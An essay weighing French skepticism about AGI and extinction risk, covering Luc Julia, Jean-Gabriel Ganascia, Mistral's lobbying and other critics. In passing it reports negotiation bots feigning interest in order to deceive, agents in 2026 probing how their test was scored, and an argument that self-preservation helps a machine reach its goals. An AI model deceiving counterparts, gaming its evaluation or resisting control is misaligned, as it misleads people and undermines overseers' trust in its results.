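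The new proofs do in a sense recombine known mathematics, as Julia could point out, but so do human proofs, which apply accepted rules to earlier results. Either recombination can produce a proof that nobody had, and so doesn't limit what machines can find, or these machines did something else. In both cases "nothing new" is false in mathematics, though it may still describe much of what chatbots write.

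### From tools to control

Julia's claim that people will stay in control rests mostly on the idea that machines are what programmers "have decided they should be". He still held this view in 2026. *The Illusion of the Illusion* (2026), a blog post criticizing an item in Nature, reports that he described AI in that item as "a tool created by humans, for humans" and limited by parameters that people set. The blogger objected that engineers specify the design and training but don't explicitly program much of the behavior that matters afterward.

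Some of Julia's own examples support the objection. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and shut it down 16 hours later because it was posting racist messages. Julia reasonably concludes that the designers were responsible, but they had not decided that Tay should be racist. They had failed to predict its behavior, though they could still turn it off.

He also discusses two Facebook chatbots from 2017 that newspapers accused of inventing a secret language. He is right that the story was overblown, but he goes on to say that a robot with one task "cannot create another task on its own". Mike Lewis and colleagues, who ran the research, reported in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) that their bots sometimes feigned interest in an item worth nothing to them, so that they could later "compromise" by giving it up. Nobody had programmed them to do this. The bots had created a subtask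 that helped with the assigned one. OpenAI's agents did the same on a much larger scale in July 2026, when they tried to learn how their test was scored.

Julia also denies that the decisions of deep neural networks are unexplainable. He writes that engineers know how the systems work and which variables to change. For a refused loan, they can calculate the smallest change in income or debt that would have reversed the decision. This method is useful to applicants, who learn what to do next. But it reveals very little about how a system will act in a situation nobody has tried, which people need to know to keep control of the system.

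Denying that software is intelligent does not support Julia's argument that people will stay in control of it, because a program can escape control without being intelligent. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a short program that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread faster than he expected and disabled thousands of machines, though nobody would call the Morris worm intelligent. Julia could answer that people cleaned it up within days. His best argument is that people have so far regained control of every program that escaped it. Whether that continues depends on how capable programs become, and calling them "augmented intelligence" does not settle that question.

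### The self-driving car

Colombain (2019) put Julia's boldest prediction, that the self-driving car will never exist, in a headline for the French broadcaster franceinfo, *Luc Julia : "L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas et la voiture autonome n'existera jamais"*. In his book, Julia sounds much more enthusiastic about these cars. He writes that they will cause far fewer accidents than human drivers and eventually save tens of thousands of lives, and that he would rather trust his children to one than let them drive.

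The two are consistent only if he meant a car that can drive everywhere. Engineers grade driving automation from 1 to 5. A Level 4 car needs no human driver, but only in certain places and conditions, while a Level 5 car can go anywhere a person could drive. Renault was already demonstrating a car it ranked at Level 4 when Fortune (2018) tested it. In his book, Julia describes Level 5 as full autonomy and argues that there will always be special cases that nobody has programmed.

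His example is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 as she pushed her bicycle across a road. He explains that the system assigned too low a probability to a cyclist being at that spot. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that the software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, which is close to his diagnosis. He still held the general view in 2025, when he said in the Capgemini Research Institute's *Rewiring today's factories to code tomorrow's cars* that test tracks will never cover every scenario. His engineers simulate some of the missing scenarios, such as a kangaroo jumping in front of the car.

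No list of driving situations will ever be complete, but a self-driving car can often handle situations that aren't on the list, and when it can't, it can stop. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Remote employees can advise its cars when the software is uncertain. HCSP (2026), a French policy paper from May, finds that commercial service has begun in a few cities, always with American or Chinese technology.

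So the headline is wrong as most people would read it, and the Level 5 version is still unsettled. Julia's forecast about safety has been more accurate. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's researchers estimated that its cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had.

### The argument after ChatGPT

On June 18, 2025, the Senate's economic affairs committee questioned Julia as an AI specialist, in a session announced in the Sénat's *Convocation* (2025). That summer the philosopher Thibaut Giraud criticized his testimony in a video on the YouTube channel Monsieur Phi, and Libération published a fact-check of the controversy on August 22.

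Julia's technical case against chatbots relies heavily on their errors. In the December 2025 talk he said that ChatGPT was wrong 40% of the time that September, and that specialized systems working from trusted data can reach 99% accuracy. The 40% matches a result published in September 2025 by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. But NewsGuard based its questions on false stories already in circulation, and designed some of them to get the chatbot to spread those stories. Another chatbot, Claude, failed 10% of the time on the same test. The figure measures how often ChatGPT repeated known falsehoods, not its error rate on ordinary questions.

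His explanation of the errors is better. El Khoury (2026), in *5 Takeaways from The AI Illusion*, quotes him as writing, "Saying 'I don't know' loses points!" A model that gains nothing by admitting ignorance will learn to guess. This implies that developers could reduce the guessing by changing the scoring, so it is odd to treat the errors as permanent. Julia adds that a model has no internal way to tell true statements from false ones. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found otherwise in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). When they asked large models to estimate the probability that their own answers were right, the estimates were fairly accurate on several kinds of question.

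The new book also narrows his main claim. Its publisher describes AGI as "scientifically impossible with current approaches", and El Khoury reports that Julia believes no increase in data or computing power will change this. That leaves open the possibility of AGI by some other approach, a possibility the title of the 2019 book did not suggest.

It also depends heavily on what counts as current. Julia mostly describes systems that learn which words tend to appear together in human text. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* described a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek built by taking such a system and training it on problems with checkable answers, without human examples of how to reason through them. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. The method is close to AlphaGo Zero's, except that it starts with a model already trained on a great deal of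 human writing. It works best where a computer can check the answer, which isn't possible for much of what people do. This limit is a stronger reason to doubt that AGI is near than the claim that machines only recombine.

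## Whether French skepticism rests on industrial interest

France has AI companies to protect, and those companies can expect lighter regulation if governments don't believe AI could cause human extinction. Readers who find some of Ganascia's and Julia's arguments weak may suspect that the two men were really defending French business. This suspicion is reasonable about the head of Mistral AI, France's best-known AI company, and partly right about Julia, but little evidence supports it in Ganascia's case.

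### What French industry stands to gain

Mistral builds language models and competes with OpenAI. During the 2025–26 session, it told an inquiry of the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house of parliament, that it had 1,000 employees, a valuation of 12 billion euros and a target of 1 billion euros in revenue by the end of the year. The French state also has high hopes for AI. Around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the president announced 109 billion euros of private investment in AI, according to another Assemblée nationale document.

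Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, calls the fascination with AGI "very religious". "I'm a strong atheist. So I don't believe in AGI," he said (Hogg, 2024, *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI*). In February 2026 he dismissed many warnings of extreme risk as attempts to distract people, according to *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*.

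Mistral has also lobbied. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that tracks corporate lobbying in Brussels, reported that Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha had privileged access to top decision-makers during negotiations over the EU's AI Act. It said they used the French and German governments to weaken the requirements on developers of general-purpose AI. One link between Mistral and the French government was Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs, who later told the Assemblée nationale under oath that he had cofounded the company. *French Senators Criticize Government's Role in EU AI Act Negotiations* (PYMNTS, 2023) reports that in December 2023 senators criticized the government's position and alleged that a lobbyist with conflicts of interest, whom they named as O, had influenced it.

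But the lobbying does not seem to have depended on skepticism about extinction. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the companies' pretext was that Europe needed its own champions, an argument people can accept whatever they think about the singularity.

Mensch's financial interest may explain why he calls belief in AGI religious, but it doesn't make the comparison any better or worse than when Ganascia made it from a university post in 2017. A speaker's interest matters much more when people have to take the speaker's word for something. If Mistral announced that its models had passed a safety test that nobody else could run, its interest would be a good reason for doubt. But anyone can check most of the arguments in the French books, so the writers' interests matter much less there.

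### Dates

Ganascia made his case long before Mistral existed. In June 2014, a few days before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, he discussed Kurzweil in an interview with Gras, in *De l’intelligence artificielle aux humanités numériques*. Kurzweil had said he was only repeating von Neumann's argument about exponential technology. Ganascia replied that von Neumann had said something different, and that exponential growth in what technology can do doesn't mean it can surpass people. He also distinguished the transhumanists from AGI researchers, as he did again ten years later.

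According to Choiseul France (2024), Mistral's founders started the company in May 2023, almost nine years after that interview and six years after *Le mythe de la singularité*. The government announced its national AI strategy in 2018, also after both. Ganascia therefore could not have been protecting the company or the strategy in the interview or the book.

The dates are weaker evidence against an industrial motive in Julia's case. His book also came out before Mistral existed, but in 2019 he was already an executive at Samsung, which had opened an AI laboratory in Paris in 2018 and put him in charge of it.

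Ganascia could still have had an interest as a university researcher, because researchers need grants and a public scare about AI might reduce them. But fear of AI also attracts funding for research on making machines behave ethically, which his own team does, so it is hard to say whether this interest would make him more or less skeptical.

Dates also don't show why a skeptic becomes prominent. Ministers and employers may invite experts whose views are convenient, even if those experts formed their views honestly years earlier. This seems a more plausible way for industry to have shaped the French debate.

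### Posts and the 2023 committee

Ganascia has been a professor since 1988 at a public university in Paris that is now part of Sorbonne University. From 2016 to 2021 he also chaired the ethics committee of the CNRS, a public research organization. He has an academic reputation to defend but no known stake in an AI company.

Julia has spent much of his career in industry. He was Samsung's vice-president for innovation when CESE, a French advisory assembly, questioned him about AI in *Questions à Luc JULIA* (2019), and he became Renault's chief scientific officer in 2021. His job at Renault can't explain his view that a car will never drive itself everywhere, because he published it two years before he joined, although the view is convenient for a carmaker that doesn't run driverless taxis.

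Julia's views also gave him a role in government. In August 2023 he and Mensch sat on the same panel at the annual conference of Medef, the main French employers' federation. Julia called AI a toolbox, according to Medef's *Revivez #LaREF23* (2023). At the conference, Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne promised a committee on generative AI, and three weeks later she appointed both men to it.

The announcement, Hôtel de Matignon's *La Première ministre, Élisabeth BORNE, a installé le premier comité de l'intelligence* (2023), lists fifteen members, including the two co-chairs, the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure. Five members are listed with company posts: at Google, Meta (LeCun), Mistral (Mensch), Dassault Systèmes and the sports retailer Decathlon. The list describes Julia only as an expert in generative AI and O as a consultant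 and former minister, omitting their respective ties to Renault and Mistral. Counting these two, seven of the fifteen had ties to companies that build or use AI. The committee also included a trade unionist from the CFDT, but no prominent proponent of the view that AI is dangerous.

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission did not dismiss existential risk in its March 2024 report, as one would expect it to if industry had simply dictated the result. On whether people should be afraid of AI, it answered "No, but as with any tool, we must be vigilant". It called an existential threat hypothetical and said it might never materialize, but asked for a French capacity to evaluate the most advanced systems. The government announced an institute for this in early 2025. The commission also expects machines to surpass people "in many, many areas", gradually and on an uncertain timetable. Julia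 expects less from machines in his own book, although his name is on the report.

The commission did not look closely at the warnings it was answering. It wrote that 60 people had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, when hundreds had. Its footnote cites a different text, the March 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause. The government also had an economic interest in public calm about AI, since the commission estimated that AI could add between 250 and 420 billion euros to France's GDP by 2034.

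"French skepticism" is a view held by some French experts rather than by the country as a whole. The public was less calm than the experts. In a 2023 survey that the commission quotes, 68% of French respondents wanted a pause in AI development, compared with 74% of Americans and 79% of Chinese.

### Whom the arguments help

Ganascia's advice is awkward for the industry because readers who come to distrust Altman and Musk as he does have a reason to want more control over AI companies. He did want the same thing as the companies when he rejected the open letter asking for a pause, telling Visionary Marketing that in all his years of research he had never seen a "non-human mind". Distrust of American owners could also help Mistral, which presents itself as an independent European supplier. But Ganascia objects to private owners having too much power, and that objection would apply to a French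 owner as well.

Julia's arguments are more useful to industry. He has complained that too many rules cripple innovation. In their book, Julia and Khayat warn that alarmists may help bring on a third "AI winter", a period when interest and funding collapse. They fear this would stop research just as it was becoming productive.

In their own history of the field, disappointment was enough to end the funding twice, without any fear of robots. They explain the first winter, in the early 1970s, by a decade of failure in language and translation, and the second, in the late 1980s, by slow results after high hopes. The figures since then don't support the warning either. In 2023, the year of both the pause letter and the extinction statement, generative AI start-ups raised 22 billion dollars, up from 4.3 billion in 2022, according to the French commission. Alarm may even attract investors, since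 a machine that could take over the world would have to be very capable.

Still, Julia's arguments are poorly suited to selling AI. In the same passage, he says that people who promise AI will solve all our problems are also talking nonsense, and his book claims that AI doesn't exist.

It is also unclear which view serves industry best. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called the idea that AI could end humanity completely absurd, according to Developpez.com's *L'idée que l'IA pourrait mettre fin à l'humanité est une absurdité totale* (July 2026). Altman, one of the largest buyers of such chips, warns of danger. Pajot (2024), in a study for the French foreign-policy institute IFRI, describes competing stories about AI risk that push regulators to focus on long-term dangers, or to favor or oppose open-source models. If executives profit from both alarm and calm, an argument's usefulness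 to some company is weak evidence about why anyone makes it.

### Skeptics who reason differently

Other skeptics in France make arguments that draw little on Ganascia's or Julia's, and most have no obvious commercial motive.

Jean-Louis Dessalles, a researcher at Télécom Paris, argues in *Des intelligences très artificielles* (2019) that learning from statistics misses some basic mechanisms of human thought, such as the sense of what is relevant. His theory measures how unexpected an event is as U = C_w − C_d, where C_w is the complexity of producing the event and C_d is the length of its shortest description. A lottery that draws six numbers out of 49 has 13,983,816 possible results, so any one of them takes about 24 bits to produce. Most also take about 24 bits to describe, but "one to six" takes only a few, and people would be astonished if it came up. Engineers could try to add the mechanism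 that Dessalles says is missing. Today's chatbots can already explain why that draw would be astonishing, so either they have learned something like the mechanism or they can produce the explanation without it.

Giuseppe Longo, an Italian mathematician at the École normale supérieure in Paris, is skeptical of what machines can learn from data alone. *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (2017), which he wrote with Cristian Calude, uses Ramsey theory to show that a large enough database must contain meaningless patterns. This branch of mathematics shows that a large enough collection can't be completely disordered. Among any six people, for instance, there are always three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. The paper is a good warning to anyone who thinks data can replace theory, but engineers can usually catch a meaningless pattern by testing it on fresh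 data. Longo also argues that living things are not digital machines, because no physical measurement is exact and tiny differences can grow. That is a serious difficulty for uploading a mind, but a machine could outperform an organism without resembling it.

The Paris neuroscientist Romain Brette questions the comparison on neuroscientific grounds. Neuroscientists often say that neurons "encode" a sound or an image. Brette objected in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019) that an experimenter can see the code by comparing the neurons' activity with the sound, whereas the brain has only the activity. If he is right, it is much less clear that the brain runs a program that engineers could copy. But the engineers behind AlphaGo Zero did not copy a Go player's brain, so his argument has little bearing on systems built in other ways.

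Yann LeCun, the French AI pioneer, expects human-level AI but doubts that language models will lead to it. He wants to build systems that use a "world model" to predict the result of each possible action, then choose the action whose predicted result scores best. After leaving Meta he founded a company in Paris, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to build them, so he gains if investors lose faith in language models. He also worked in the industry in 2019, when he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* that evolution gave animals a drive to survive and dominate, and that machines would not have one unless people built it in. Their argument doesn't answer the claim that self-preservation helps a machine achieve almost any goal. LeCun would add guardrails to the score, but a system that plans ahead to maximize a score is closer than a chatbot to the kind of machine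 that people warn about, and its safety depends heavily on whether people get the score right.

Michael I. Jordan, the American researcher at Inria, thinks that talk of superintelligence distracts from a harder engineering problem. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* (2018), he recalled that a geneticist saw white spots on an ultrasound during his wife's pregnancy. A British study had linked such spots to Down syndrome, and the geneticist put the risk at one in twenty. Jordan found that the hospital's machine had a higher resolution than the one in the study, so the spots could well have been noise. He worked out that many couples were probably getting the same bad advice, and that some were losing healthy babies to miscarriages caused by the follow-up test. No intelligent machine was involved, but people died because nobody had checked where the numbers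 came from. Jordan's skepticism gives governments a reason to supervise AI more closely.

The magazine NVO accuses technology giants of exploiting the fear of extinction. It has its own interest, which Mistral hardly shares, because its publisher, the CGT union, would rather the public debate be about work.

### The charge of technocracy, and French believers

Some French critics think Ganascia is too soft on technology. Pièces et main d'œuvre, an anti-industrial group from Grenoble, published a satire of him, *Le Jean-Gabriel illustré*, which presents him as a typical member of France's lukewarm, media-friendly technocracy. The group accuses him of *critique d'accompagnement*, mild criticism that goes along with a technology instead of stopping it. On this view, an ethics committee helps industry by making its products respectable.

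The charge of industrial interest has some merit, because Ganascia wants to keep machines under control and has never asked people to stop building them. But much of the satire is personal abuse, and its narrator is still waiting for Ganascia's books to arrive when it ends. It cites his committees and his tone as evidence, but no payment from any company. A critic may also take a moderate position out of conviction.

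Other French-language authors expect machines to overtake people. The surgeon and entrepreneur Laurent Alexandre published *La guerre des intelligences* in 2017, the same year as Ganascia's book, and argued that people would have to enhance their brains to keep up. He has chaired a company that sequences DNA, so he too had a business interest related to his subject. The Belgian anthropologist Paul Jorion, who worked on AI for British Telecom in the late 1980s, announced that the singularity had arrived in *L'avènement de la Singularité* (2024). Their books sold well in the same market as the skeptics' books, so French readers have had access to both views.

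### The same tests for those who warn

Anyone who applies these tests to the skeptics should also apply them to the people who warn of danger. Many of them work for AI companies, which usually pay their staff partly in shares. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that after Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 10%. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laboratories and countries to cooperate on the pace of development and admit more outside observers. An agreed pace could help a leading company keep its lead, though outside observers would mostly be a burden to it.

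Musk is easier to suspect, because he signed the letter asking for a pause in March 2023, the same month he incorporated his own AI company, xAI. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) accept that Amodei, Altman and Musk may have selfish reasons for wanting a slowdown, but argue that dismissing the danger could still be catastrophic.

Some people have risked their own money to warn about AI. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Russell, who also warns about AI, holds a university post much like Ganascia's. Bengio is a professor too, but in 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to develop safer AI, and donors are more likely to support it if they think the danger is real.

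Good and Vinge published their warnings decades before any of these companies existed. Even Altman, Ganascia's favorite example of a firefighter who lights fires, wrote in a February 2015 post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, ten months before he helped found OpenAI. If the date of Ganascia's 2014 interview is good evidence that he wasn't working for Mistral, the date of Altman's post is some evidence that he didn't invent the danger to sell ChatGPT.
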